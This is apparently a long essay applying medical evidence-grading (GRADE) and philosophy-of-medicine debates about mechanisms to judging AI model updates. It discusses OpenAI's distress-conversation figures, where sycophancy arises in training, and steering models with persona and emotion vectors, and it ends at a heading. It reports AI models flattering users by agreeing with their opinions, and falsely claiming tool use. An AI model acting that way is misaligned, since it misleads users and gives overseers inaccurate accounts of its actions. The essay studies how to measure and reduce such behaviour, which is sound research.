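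These were randomized trials, so confounding does not explain why the effects shrank. Small trials often miss the true effect by a wide margin, and those that err in a favorable direction attract attention. Schünemann and colleagues describe a trial of beta blockers in surgical patients, which the researchers stopped early because the results looked so good. Two of 59 treated patients died or had a heart attack, compared with 18 of 53 untreated ones, a relative risk of 0.10. If five of those events had happened in the treated group instead, the result would not have been statistically significant.

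A developer can largely avoid this problem in its tests by running thousands of prompts. Incident reports are more like the small trials. If a developer received 18 reports of a fault in the month before an update and two in the month after, it should expect the true improvement to be smaller than ninefold.

### Rollback as a withdrawal test

Glasziou and colleagues argue that an effect is easiest to recognize when a stable condition changes suddenly. If a fault appears when a developer releases a version and disappears when the developer rolls it back, there are two sudden changes. Doctors reason the same way when a rash fades after a patient stops taking a drug.

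Suppose a fault's rate jumps once and drops once in 60 days of logs, on the days an update was released and rolled back. If the jump had nothing to do with the update, it had a 1 in 60 chance of falling on the release day. The drop is weaker evidence, because the developer chose the rollback day in response to the jump. A surge caused by a news story, for example, might have been about to end anyway.

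For this test, counting the fault in a random sample of conversations from before, during and after the release is better than counting complaints, because users who hear about a rollback may stop looking for the fault. OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025 after a rise in content flags. A quick return to the earlier flag rate would have been evidence that the new version was responsible.

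GRADE has no separate rule for withdrawing a treatment, but *GRADE guidelines* (2011) lists the speed of the response as something reviewers may consider. A panel could therefore count a rapid rise after release and a rapid fall after withdrawal in favor of rating up if the effect is also large. The developer can often get better evidence, without exposing users to the withdrawn version, by running both versions on conversations recorded during the surge.

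### Faults that only the new version shows

Core GRADE accepts evidence from studies without a control group for harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. One such harm in the colonoscopy study was intestinal bleeding, which sent 1.64 per 1,000 patients to the hospital within 30 days.

Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) argue more broadly in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* that a control group adds nothing if the event can happen only to treated patients, or if the outcome without treatment is certain, such as death within a short time. One of the three works for ZOLL, which sells defibrillators and has an interest in how strictly officials judge evidence about these devices.

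A developer can check whether the background rate of a fault is close to zero. Suppose 40 of 100,000 replies from the new version contain a false claim of tool use, and none of 100,000 from the old version do. By the rule of three, the old version's true rate could be as high as 3 per 100,000. Even then, the change to the new version would account for more than nine-tenths of the 40 cases.

The panel could rate this as high-certainty evidence that the new version causes the fault, if users are still making the same kinds of requests. If people had begun sharing a joke prompt that asks chatbots to pretend to use tools, the old version might have shown the fault too. The developer could check by running the joke prompt on the old version.

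### Dose-response

Increasing a cause often increases its effect. In a meta-analysis of radiotherapy after prostate surgery, each additional gray, a unit of radiation dose, was associated with a 2% increase in relapse-free survival. Guyatt and colleagues regard such a dose-response gradient as a reason to be more confident that the treatment causes the effect.

But a gradient can mislead, as studies of coffee and pancreatic cancer did. Murad, Verbeek and colleagues (2023), in *GRADE guidance 38*, give the figures from one of them:

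| Cups of coffee a day | Relative risk of pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 1–2 | 2.1 |
| 3–4 | 2.8 |
| 5 or more | 3.2 |

Later studies that followed people over time found that coffee did not cause the cancer. Smoking does, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee, so cancer rates rose with coffee drinking as well as with smoking.

The coffee result also shows that a large effect can be misleading, because its relative risk of 3.2 is well above Core GRADE's first threshold. According to Murad and colleagues, smoking 40 cigarettes a day roughly doubles the risk of pancreatic cancer. By the formula above, smoking alone could not have produced a false relative risk that large, so chance or another flaw in the study probably contributed.

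Murad and colleagues want reviewers to check that a dose-response gradient is credible before they rate up the evidence. The analysis should include at least three doses and adjust for plausible confounders, and the gradient should appear within studies as well as between them. A known mechanism makes the gradient more credible. Even a credible gradient justifies rating up by only one level.

Data on how heavily people use chatbots can be confounded, as the coffee studies were by smoking. In the trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues, heavier users did worse, but loneliness could have led to both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. A panel should not rate up for this gradient.

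A developer can create a more trustworthy gradient by varying the share of its training data that teaches a behavior. It might train four versions with different shares of examples in which the model disagrees with the user, and test them on the same prompts. The results could look like this invented example:

| Share of training examples with disagreement | Sycophantic replies | Needlessly harsh replies |
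|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 2% |
| 5% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 4% | 9% |

Because the developer sets the dose, this evidence starts with a rating of high, and the dose-response gradient does not raise it. The gradient does suggest that these examples, rather than some other part of the update, reduced sycophancy. The last increase in dose, from 10% to 20%, removed one percentage point of sycophantic replies and added five points of harsh ones.

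The training data can still introduce confounding. If the total amount of data stays fixed, adding examples of disagreement means removing other examples, and that removal may have changed the model. The developer can check this by training another version with neutral examples in place of the added disagreement examples. It should also train more than one model at each dose, since two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

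The amount of data is only one measure of dose, because some kinds of example have far more effect per token than others, as Anthropic found with ethical dilemmas. Researchers can also vary the strength of a model's internal features, which is a different kind of dose and belongs with mechanistic evidence.

### Biases that would have hidden the effect

Core GRADE leaves out the GRADE Working Group's third reason to rate up, which is that the remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* adds the converse for questions of safety, that an important harm is unlikely if the studies found little or no harm even though every plausible bias would have exaggerated it.

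Both situations can occur with chatbots. Suppose a router sends the most difficult conversations to a new model, and the new model still fails less often than the old one. Because its conversations were harder, its true advantage is probably larger than it looks. Or suppose newspapers warn that an update is dangerous, which should prompt more users to report problems. If the number of reports stays flat, the developer has some reason to think the update did not make things much worse.

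Core GRADE uses the same reasoning only to decide against rating down. This is more cautious, because a panel can rarely be sure it has thought of every bias.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. It reported comparisons with the August version of GPT-5, from both live use and automated tests. It also reported a comparison with GPT-4o, an older model, by clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies.

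| Subject | Undesired replies in live use | Undesired replies according to clinicians | Failures on automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | Down 65% | Down 39% | From 73% to 8% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Down 65% | Down 52% | From 23% to 9% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | Down about 80% | Down 42% | From 50% to 3% |

The reductions in live use correspond to relative risks of 0.35, 0.35 and about 0.20. If they come from comparing conversations before and after the update, the evidence starts at low certainty, and the effects are large enough to rate it up one level. I would leave it at low because OpenAI published no confidence intervals and introduced other safeguards at around the same time, so the figure for self-harm reflects those safeguards as well as the new model.

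The live figures also depend on an automated system that flags rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly alter the results. Suppose a developer revised such a system and false alarms rose from 20% to 60% of the conversations it flagged. If the replies in those harmless conversations were always acceptable, the measured failure rate would halve without any improvement in the model.

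The automated tests start at a high rating because OpenAI ran both versions on them, but the largest reductions should count for less. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such a test favors any later model with different weaknesses. If two models each fail on 5% of messages but never on the same ones, the second will get a perfect score on a test made of the first model's failures.

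Failures fell by about 90% on the new mental health test and 95% on the new emotional reliance test, but by only 47% and 44% on two older self-harm tests. OpenAI had the older tests before it launched the August version, so it did not design them around that version's failures. The difference may also reflect earlier training, since OpenAI had worked on self-harm for longer and had less left to fix.

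The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. If each reply has a correct rating and clinicians err equally often in both directions, 75% agreement means that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time. These errors make an improvement look smaller. A true fall in undesired replies from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%, would appear as a reduction of about 49%. The disagreement is therefore no reason to doubt that the new model was better.

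Other features of the review could have exaggerated the improvement. OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. Some clinicians in its network also wrote ideal replies for the company and might prefer a model whose answers resemble their own. The comparison with GPT-4o is also indirect, because some of the improvement may have come with the August version.

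For example, a grader could conclude with moderate certainty that the October version gave fewer undesired replies than the August version. The best evidence for this is the older self-harm tests, which the grader would rate down one level because their prompts are harder than most users' messages. The grader would have only low certainty that the reduction in live use was as large as 65% to 80%. The grader should also record possible harms, such as the rise in made-up answers from 49% to 52% on a test of about 4,000 factual questions.

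OpenAI reported figures on the model's replies but not on what happened to the users who received them. The evidence that people in distress fared better therefore rates low at best, however large the reductions. To raise that rating, OpenAI would have to find out whether more of these users contacted a crisis line, a doctor or a friend.

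## The philosophical case for mechanistic reasoning, and its critics

OpenAI's figures for users in distress show how often each model gave a bad reply, but not why the newer model gave fewer. GRADE works mostly with this kind of evidence, which compares outcomes with and without a treatment. Several philosophers of medicine object that GRADE neglects mechanistic evidence, or evidence about the parts and processes by which a cause produces its effect. Their debate with defenders of evidence-based medicine is about drugs and diseases, and both sides rely on cases from medical history.

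### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that researchers normally have to show two things to establish a cause in medicine. The first is that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, even after researchers allow for the effect's other known causes. The second is that a mechanism links the two and can account for that difference.

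Russo and Williamson later developed the argument with three other philosophers in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013). They argue that the two kinds of evidence complement each other, so hierarchies should not rank one below the other. They do not require a separate study for each kind, because a very good trial can provide both if it leaves no plausible explanation of its result except that some mechanism connects the treatment with the outcome.

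Evidence of a difference is not enough by itself to establish a cause, because two things can vary together for many reasons. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen over time, but nobody thinks one causes the other, because we know of no process that could connect them. Even randomized trials can produce puzzling results. In July 2000 a researcher randomly divided 3,393 people who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups and arranged a prayer for one group. The records showed that this group had spent less time in hospital, years before anyone prayed. Clarke and colleagues think we should reject the conclusion that the prayer shortened those earlier stays, because everything we know about disease and recovery makes such a mechanism very improbable.

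Mechanistic evidence has the opposite weakness. Exercise burns calories, but it also increases appetite, so we cannot tell from these mechanisms alone whether people who exercise more will lose weight. Clarke and colleagues call this problem masking, and the remedy is to compare people who exercise more with people who exercise less. They liken the two kinds of evidence to reinforced concrete, in which the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension.

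The 1892 cholera epidemic in Hamburg shows how a mechanism can settle an argument. Neighboring Altona was downstream of Hamburg's sewage but had almost no cholera. Unlike Hamburg, it filtered its water through sand. Some scientists still doubted that the filters were responsible. Robert Koch, who had identified the cholera bacterium in 1884, therefore counted the bacteria in the water before and after filtration. The filters removed them, and most people then accepted his explanation.

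The philosopher John Worrall makes a different objection to randomized trials. Randomization gives each hidden factor, such as how much people exercise, a good chance of being balanced between the groups, but that doesn't make it likely that all of them are balanced. He is right, but a trial doesn't need perfect balance, because its confidence interval allows for the combined effect of all the chance differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones.

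### Streptomycin and tuberculosis

Clarke and colleagues' main case is the antibiotic streptomycin. American researchers discovered it in 1944 and found that it stopped tuberculosis bacteria from growing in the laboratory and cured infected guinea pigs. It also produced some spectacular recoveries in patients. The British Medical Research Council then ran one of the first randomized trials in medicine, enrolling 107 patients from January 1947, all aged 15 to 30 with severe tuberculosis in both lungs. Both groups stayed in bed for six months, the standard treatment, and one also received streptomycin for the first four.

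| Result | Streptomycin and bed rest (55 patients) | Bed rest only (52 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Considerable improvement on X-rays after six months | 28 (51%) | 4 (8%) |
| Died within six months | 4 (7%) | 14 (27%) |
| Died within five years | 58% | 67% |

The researchers did not know the five-year figures when they published their report in 1948, but they were already cautious. Penicillin could clear an infection in a week or two, whereas streptomycin took months, which gave the bacteria time to evolve resistance. The researchers had therefore tested the patients' bacteria during the trial. By the end of the second month, 63% of the patients they examined had resistant strains.

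This discovery also suggested that adding a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), might kill the few resistant bacteria before they could multiply. The researchers started another trial, in which patients received streptomycin, PAS or both. Patients who took both drugs improved most. Among patients who still had detectable bacteria after six months, 89% of those on both drugs had strains fully sensitive to streptomycin, compared with 21% of those on streptomycin alone. Doctors still treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, partly to keep resistant bacteria from multiplying.

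Clarke and colleagues conclude that a doctor who looked only at the first trial would have considered streptomycin an excellent treatment, although in the long run it was no better than bed rest. There were too few patients to establish the long-run claim. The five-year results are compatible with anything from 27 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 9 more, so streptomycin alone may have had a substantial lasting benefit.

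The first half is more convincing, and it applies to GRADE as well as to simpler hierarchies. Reviewers using Core GRADE can rate down a six-month result as evidence about five-year survival, but only if they have a reason to think the effect will change. Here that reason came from the laboratory. The researchers still relied on another randomized trial, rather than laboratory evidence, to show that the combination worked. The case shows that researchers can use mechanistic evidence to decide what to worry about and what to test next, which is less than the Russo–Williamson thesis requires.

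### Cartwright on carrying results elsewhere

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepts that an ideal randomized trial can show that a treatment worked for the people who took part. As Wilde (2023) explains in *The EBM+ movement*, Cartwright thinks this is not enough because doctors want to know whether the treatment will work for other people, which the trial alone cannot show.

A treatment usually needs other conditions, or supporting factors, in order to work. A trial can succeed without anyone knowing what these factors are, because randomization distributes them between the groups. But the result then depends on how common they happened to be among the participants. In the simplest case, where the treatment does nothing without one particular factor:

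average effect = share of people who have the factor × effect on those people

Suppose a treatment prevents 20 deaths per 100 people who have the factor. If 60% of the participants have it, a trial will find that the treatment prevents 12 deaths per 100. In a country where only 10% have it, the treatment will prevent 2. Both figures are correct, and a bigger trial in the first country would not help predict the figure for the second country.

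Cartwright's best-known example is a nutrition program in Tamil Nadu, India, that gave families extra food and taught mothers how to feed their children. Independent surveys found that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar program in Bangladesh had little or no effect. According to Clarke and colleagues, the Bangladeshi program taught the wrong people, because the children's paternal grandmothers bought and prepared the food there.

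Drugs can fail in the same way. Benoxaprofen, a painkiller, worked well in trials with patients aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients once doctors prescribed it widely. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people often have reduced liver function, so doctors could have suspected the danger from what they already knew.

Mark Petticrew and Iain Chalmers, two medical researchers, replied to Cartwright that doctors should presume that a review of good trials in varied populations applies to other people too. Cartwright answered, "We should not adopt default positions; we should have evidence." Guyatt and colleagues adopt a similar default in Core GRADE, where they presume that a treatment's relative effect is much the same in different patients. But they have some evidence for it, because researchers have looked for differences in relative effect between kinds of patient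 in many trials and have seldom found real ones.

That track record comes from medical treatments, and it may not extend to nutrition programs. Clarke and colleagues cite the epidemiologist Cesar Victora and others, who argue that people are likely to respond similarly to a treatment when few steps separate it from its effect. A pill has to reach its target in the body, but a nutrition program also has to change what families buy, who cooks and which child eats, and any of these steps can go differently in another country. Cartwright's objection is therefore strongest where success depends on how people behave.

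### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and raised deaths

Critics of mechanistic reasoning cite an equally famous case. After a heart attack, many patients have extra, early heartbeats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, reasoning that they would prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this reasoning. The researchers first gave each patient the drugs to see whether they suppressed the extra beats. If they did, the researchers randomly assigned the patient to continue with a drug or take a placebo. In 1989 the researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them had died. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died,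 compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). That is one additional death for about every 21 patients treated.

The drugs had changed the heartbeat exactly as doctors intended, but deaths still more than doubled, and the researchers could not explain why. This is a problem for the Russo–Williamson thesis, because doctors were surely right to conclude that the drugs killed people without waiting for anyone to find the mechanism.

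But CAST may not show that good mechanistic evidence misleads doctors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes the philosopher Bennett Holman's fuller history of the case. Experts had disagreed about the drugs from the start. Bernard Lown, a leading cardiologist who thought extra beats could trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration and the drug companies then held a conference to decide what the companies had to prove. The cardiologist who led it had support from several of the companies and prevented critical discussion of the theory. The conference decided that trials could measure extra beats instead of deaths, and the companies promoted the theory to doctors as though experts agreed on it.

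On this account, the mistake was to accept a surrogate outcome on weak evidence. GRADE would have given some protection, since it lets reviewers lower the rating of evidence by two levels for a weak surrogate. Reviewers who did so would have rated the evidence that the drugs save lives as low at best, even if every trial of their effect on extra beats had been perfect.

Doctors' later use of CAST illustrates Cartwright's point. The trial included only people who had had a heart attack within the previous two years. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended its result to people with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, for which they had no direct evidence. Guyatt and colleagues would be more sympathetic, because they expect a drug's side effects to be similar whatever illness it treats. Whether that holds for flecainide depends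 on the mechanism by which it killed patients in CAST.

### Howick and Solomon on incomplete mechanisms

Mechanistic accounts usually leave things out. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whom Wilde quotes, thinks reasoning like that behind the heart drugs is so persuasive because such accounts often give an "illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". For example, doctors used to advise parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. The advice sounded sensible, but it led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths.

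One reason such stories so often fail is that every step has to work. Suppose a drug has to pass through five steps to help a patient, and researchers are 90% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five work is only 59%. The drug may also have an effect that the story leaves out, as encainide and flecainide evidently did.

In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) gives two general reasons for caution. The body is so complex that researchers rarely identify every mechanism a treatment affects. Even when they do, they often cannot predict how those mechanisms will respond. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat.

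Howick also gives counterexamples to the Russo–Williamson thesis. Doctors used aspirin against pain for a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they use general anesthesia even though they still do not fully understand it. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis found that mothers were much less likely to die of childbed fever if doctors disinfected their hands, but other doctors rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Russo and Williamson treat the rejection as evidence that the medical community requires a mechanism. Howick replies that many mothers would have lived if the medical community had accepted the finding without one.

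Some epidemiologists take a similar view. Fiorentino and Dammann, in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, agree that evidence of both kinds is often sufficient to establish a cause, but deny that it is necessary. They point out that handwashing and campaigns against smoking prevented disease before researchers had worked out the mechanisms.

Williamson replied to Howick that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, which a randomized trial can provide. Howick finds this circular, because it infers the mechanism from the effect that the mechanism is supposed to help establish. I don't think it is circular to infer that an effect must have come about somehow. But the reply makes the thesis much less demanding. If a good enough trial can establish the mechanism as well as the difference, the thesis gives no reason to reject such a trial, and gives a reason to ask for other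 mechanistic evidence only when the trials leave doubt.

Howick defends mechanistic reasoning only when researchers have identified all the relevant steps and accounted for their complexity. The example is radiotherapy for a large goiter, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Clinical studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks goiters and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction makes it easier to breathe. Howick therefore questions whether researchers needed the later trial that confirmed the benefit. Because clinical studies had established everything except the last, almost mechanical step, the example supports using mechanistic reasoning to finish a short argument, but not to construct a long chain of inferences.

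### Can mechanisms solve the problem of extrapolation?

Even if trials can establish a cause without knowledge of mechanisms, doctors may need that knowledge to apply the results to other patients. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that it will often help. Knowledge of mechanisms mostly comes from laboratories, so it has to be extrapolated to patients too. For example, the herbal remedy St. John's wort activated enzymes in the laboratory that break down many steroids, but in a clinical study it did not lower the levels of certain steroids.

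They also raise a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in rats and people, researchers have to study it in people, and if they understand it in people, they no longer need the rats. Steel answered that researchers need to compare only the steps where rats and people are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mold, causes cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. Researchers compared how rats, mice and people break it down and concluded that people are more like rats.

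Howick and colleagues think the human studies made the rat study redundant. This seems wrong, because by their own account the human study on the crucial step used blood samples and did not record whether anyone developed cancer. To reach their conclusion, researchers needed both the rat study, which showed that the poison causes tumors, and the blood samples, which showed that people lack the protection that mice have.

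The nutrition program in Bangladesh gives Howick and colleagues a better argument. They quote an evaluation that lists several reasons the program failed. Men did the shopping, mothers-in-law ran some of the households, and families gave the extra food to their children in place of ordinary meals or shared it with other relatives. A consultant who believed the simpler story about grandmothers might have insisted on handing the food directly to the mothers, and other family members might have resented this and mistreated the mothers. Knowing why a program failed in one place does not guarantee that a revised version will succeed.

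Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms sometimes help. Aspirin benefits people whose stroke came from a blocked artery but can harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan shows which kind a patient has had. Mechanisms also helped with the HIV drug abacavir, which caused a life-threatening reaction in about 5% of patients. At first doctors could not predict which ones. Researchers noticed that similar reactions to other drugs involved a particular part of the immune system, and traced this one to a single gene variant. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing the drug, and the reaction has become much rarer.

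### EBM+ and unchecked mechanisms

Williamson and other critics of hierarchies have formed a movement called EBM+ to get reviewers to assess mechanistic evidence as openly as they assess trials. Under its procedure, reviewers separately rate how well the evidence supports the claims that a treatment makes a difference and that a suitable mechanism exists. The causal claim then receives the lower of the two ratings. Before applying the result to other people, reviewers also assess whether the mechanisms in those people are similar enough.

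Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) use this approach to answer the critics in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*. They argue that the advice about sleeping babies and the use of the heart drugs came from plausible stories that nobody had checked. If experts had examined the evidence, they would have found little reason to think that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives.

This is a good answer to the claim that mechanistic evidence does more harm than good. But better scrutiny of that evidence would only have shown that the benefit was unproved. It could hardly have shown that the drugs were deadly, because even after the trial nobody understood how they killed people. EBM+ may stop doctors from acting on a weak mechanistic argument, but they will often still need a trial to find out what the treatment does.

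### Does GRADE discard mechanisms?

Howick complains that mechanistic evidence does not appear in the 2008 version of GRADE. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2009 version in which anything other than a randomized trial or an observational study starts at very low certainty. Both complaints are fair descriptions of how GRADE sets its starting levels. But the doctors who founded evidence-based medicine wrote in 1992 that they needed a good understanding of how diseases work to interpret studies and judge how widely the results apply, and GRADE still uses mechanisms in this way.

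The role of mechanistic reasoning is clearest in the rules on indirectness. When trials did not include the kind of patient a panel is interested in, the panel has to rely on mechanistic reasoning, which Guyatt and colleagues call "less secure" than a direct comparison. They also warn about the misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, existing drugs that many people hoped would work against COVID-19.

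Mechanistic reasoning can nevertheless outweigh trials. In 2020 and 2021, randomized trials showed that two antibody treatments, sotrovimab and a combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The antibodies attach to the spike protein on the virus's surface. The Omicron variant had a different spike, and the antibodies were much worse at neutralizing this variant in laboratory tests.

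Nobody had run a trial of the antibodies against Omicron. The WHO panel decided that the earlier trials were only very indirect evidence and that the antibodies were very unlikely to work, and it made strong recommendations against using them. The earlier trials were well conducted and only a year or two old, so doctors following a pyramid that ranks any randomized trial above any laboratory study would have kept giving the drugs.

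The laboratory evidence was much more reliable here than it had been for the heart drugs, because the panel was using it to predict a failure. A treatment succeeds only if every step works and researchers haven't overlooked a serious effect, whereas one broken essential step is enough to make it fail. The antibodies had to neutralize the virus to help patients, and they could no longer do it well. Such a prediction can still be wrong if the treatment also works by some other route, but a panel can check for that one exception more easily than for every possible side effect.

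Parkkinen and colleagues more accurately criticize tools such as GRADE for not scrutinizing the assumptions about mechanisms that researchers use to design studies. These tools also don't scrutinize the assumptions that panels use to judge indirectness. Core GRADE has a detailed checklist for deciding whether a trial is at high risk of bias, but its guidance on indirectness has no equivalent for the laboratory studies that persuade a panel to rate trials down. Two panels could therefore reach different ratings because one trusted a poor experiment, and their tables might not show it.

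### Which objections succeed

| Objection | Against a simple pyramid | Against GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores mechanistic evidence whenever trials are available | Succeeds | Fails, as the Omicron decision shows |
| It takes for granted that results apply elsewhere | Succeeds | Partly succeeds, because panels have to consider differences but presume that most are unimportant |
| It relies on mechanisms without checking the evidence for them | Succeeds | Succeeds |
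| It gives implausible claims the same rating as plausible ones | Succeeds | Largely succeeds |
| It accepts causes without separate evidence of a mechanism | Fails | Fails |
| It trusts randomization, which cannot balance every factor | Fails | Fails |

The objection about implausible claims concerns direct evidence, where mechanisms play little part in GRADE's ratings. GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down do not include the implausibility of a treatment. Howick thinks reviewers can manage without this reason, because studies of impossible treatments usually have other faults. The prayer trial, for example, measured several outcomes, found only small differences, and showed no clear effect on deaths.

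But suppose a trial has no such faults, and has a 5% chance of finding a benefit when there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If half of all treatments like this one work, a positive result makes it 94% likely that the treatment works. If only one in 1,000 does, because no known mechanism could produce the effect, the same result makes it less than 2% likely. GRADE would give the two results the same rating.

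A second independent positive trial would raise the probability that the implausible treatment works to about 20%, and a third would raise it to about 80%. This supports Howick's view that consistent results should overcome doubts about the mechanism, as they should have done for Semmelweis. It also supports Clarke and colleagues, because most panels have to decide without three large, faultless trials.

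A panel could deal with this by recording, next to the rating for each outcome, how plausible the mechanism is and what evidence supports that judgment. It should be readier to lower its confidence when a treatment has no plausible mechanism than to raise it when someone has proposed one. CAST and the advice about sleeping babies show how easily people can come up with a convincing mechanism for a treatment that kills.

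## Mechanistic evidence about language models

Doctors argue about mechanisms partly because they can observe only a few of the processes in a patient's body. A developer can record every number its language model computes and save a copy at each stage of training. But nobody fully understands what those numbers mean, so a panel has to check mechanistic evidence about a model as carefully as any other kind.

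Mechanistic evidence can explain how a behavior arose or how it works. Evidence about training identifies the data or reward that led to the behavior. Evidence about the model's internals identifies the features, or patterns of activity in the network, that produce the behavior when the model writes a reply. A developer that wants to keep sycophancy out of its next model mainly needs evidence about training. Evidence about internals is more useful for checking whether an update removed sycophancy or only suppressed it on the test prompts.

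### Which stage of training produces sycophancy?

Most researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training, in which people compare pairs of replies and the developer trains the model to write more like the ones they prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem from people's comparisons, through a biased reward signal, to a model that agrees more. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more comparisons would not help, because agreement with the user correlates with what people perceive as quality. OpenAI also partly blamed its reward signals for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

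Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this account on three small models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The models' developers had released a copy from each stage of training, so the researchers could give every copy the same three sycophancy tests. The table averages the results over the three models.

| Sycophantic behavior | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
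|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest late increases came from a later stage that rewarded answers a program could verify, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

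The usual account is therefore incomplete for these models, but preference training may still be partly responsible. AI models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, so that data could have passed on people's preference for agreement. Larger commercial models may also differ. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that did learn sycophancy from preference data, through the overall pattern of the data rather than any single example.

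Comparing stages also does not show which data within a stage caused the behavior. Yang and colleagues looked for possible sources by measuring how strongly each dataset activated an internal feature linked to sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning. But they did not retrain the models without those datasets, and they describe the scores as suggestive only. A panel should ask for that retraining experiment before it accepts a developer's explanation of where a behavior came from.

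### How researchers find a feature and test it

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a combination of increases and decreases in these numbers, called a direction, that correlates with a trait.

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this search in *Persona Vectors*. Their method starts from a description of a trait such as sycophancy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which reused the method, explains that opposing system prompts make the model write replies with and without the trait, and an AI grader checks which replies show it. Subtracting the average activations of one set from those of the other gives a persona vector for each layer. Researchers can then steer the model by adding the vector to its activations while it writes. *Persona Vectors in Games*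 (2026) measured the results in three ways: an AI grader's rating of the trait from 0 to 100, the strength of the activations along the vector, and the model's choices in games, such as how much money to share.

Yang and colleagues used a closely related method. They first drew 450 prompts from an established set of sycophancy tests. In each one, a user describes their background and opinions and asks a question with two possible answers, A and B. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations with the answer that agreed with the user and with the one that didn't:

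direction = average of (activations with the agreeing answer − activations with the other answer)

Each pair shares a prompt, so the prompt's contribution cancels out. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the prompts, because otherwise the direction might have represented the letter instead of agreement.

The researchers then changed the activations while the model was running:

steered activations = original activations + strength × direction

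Steering with a positive strength should make the model more sycophantic, and steering with a negative one should make it less so. The researchers tried six strengths at every layer on 300 new prompts and chose the layer where steering had the largest effect while the model still gave valid answers. They then steered the models on 20 open-ended prompts from users with plausible but mistaken beliefs, and an AI grader scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The margins in the table are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

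| Model | Score without steering | Change when strengthened | Change when suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 23.0 | +26.5 (± 13) | −6.2 (± 8) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | +0.8 (± 7) | −11.0 (± 6) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | +20.2 (± 13) | −5.2 (± 6) |

In each model, only one of the two changes is clearly different from zero. Developers want to reduce sycophancy, and suppressing the direction clearly did so only in OLMo 3. A test with more than 20 prompts might have shown that it also works in the other two models.

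*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the researchers found vectors for 171 emotion words. The model chose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or helping to defraud elderly people, and the researchers calculated a score for each activity from these choices, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose activation best predicted the model's choices also tended to change those choices most when used for steering (r = 0.85).

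### Steering as an experiment

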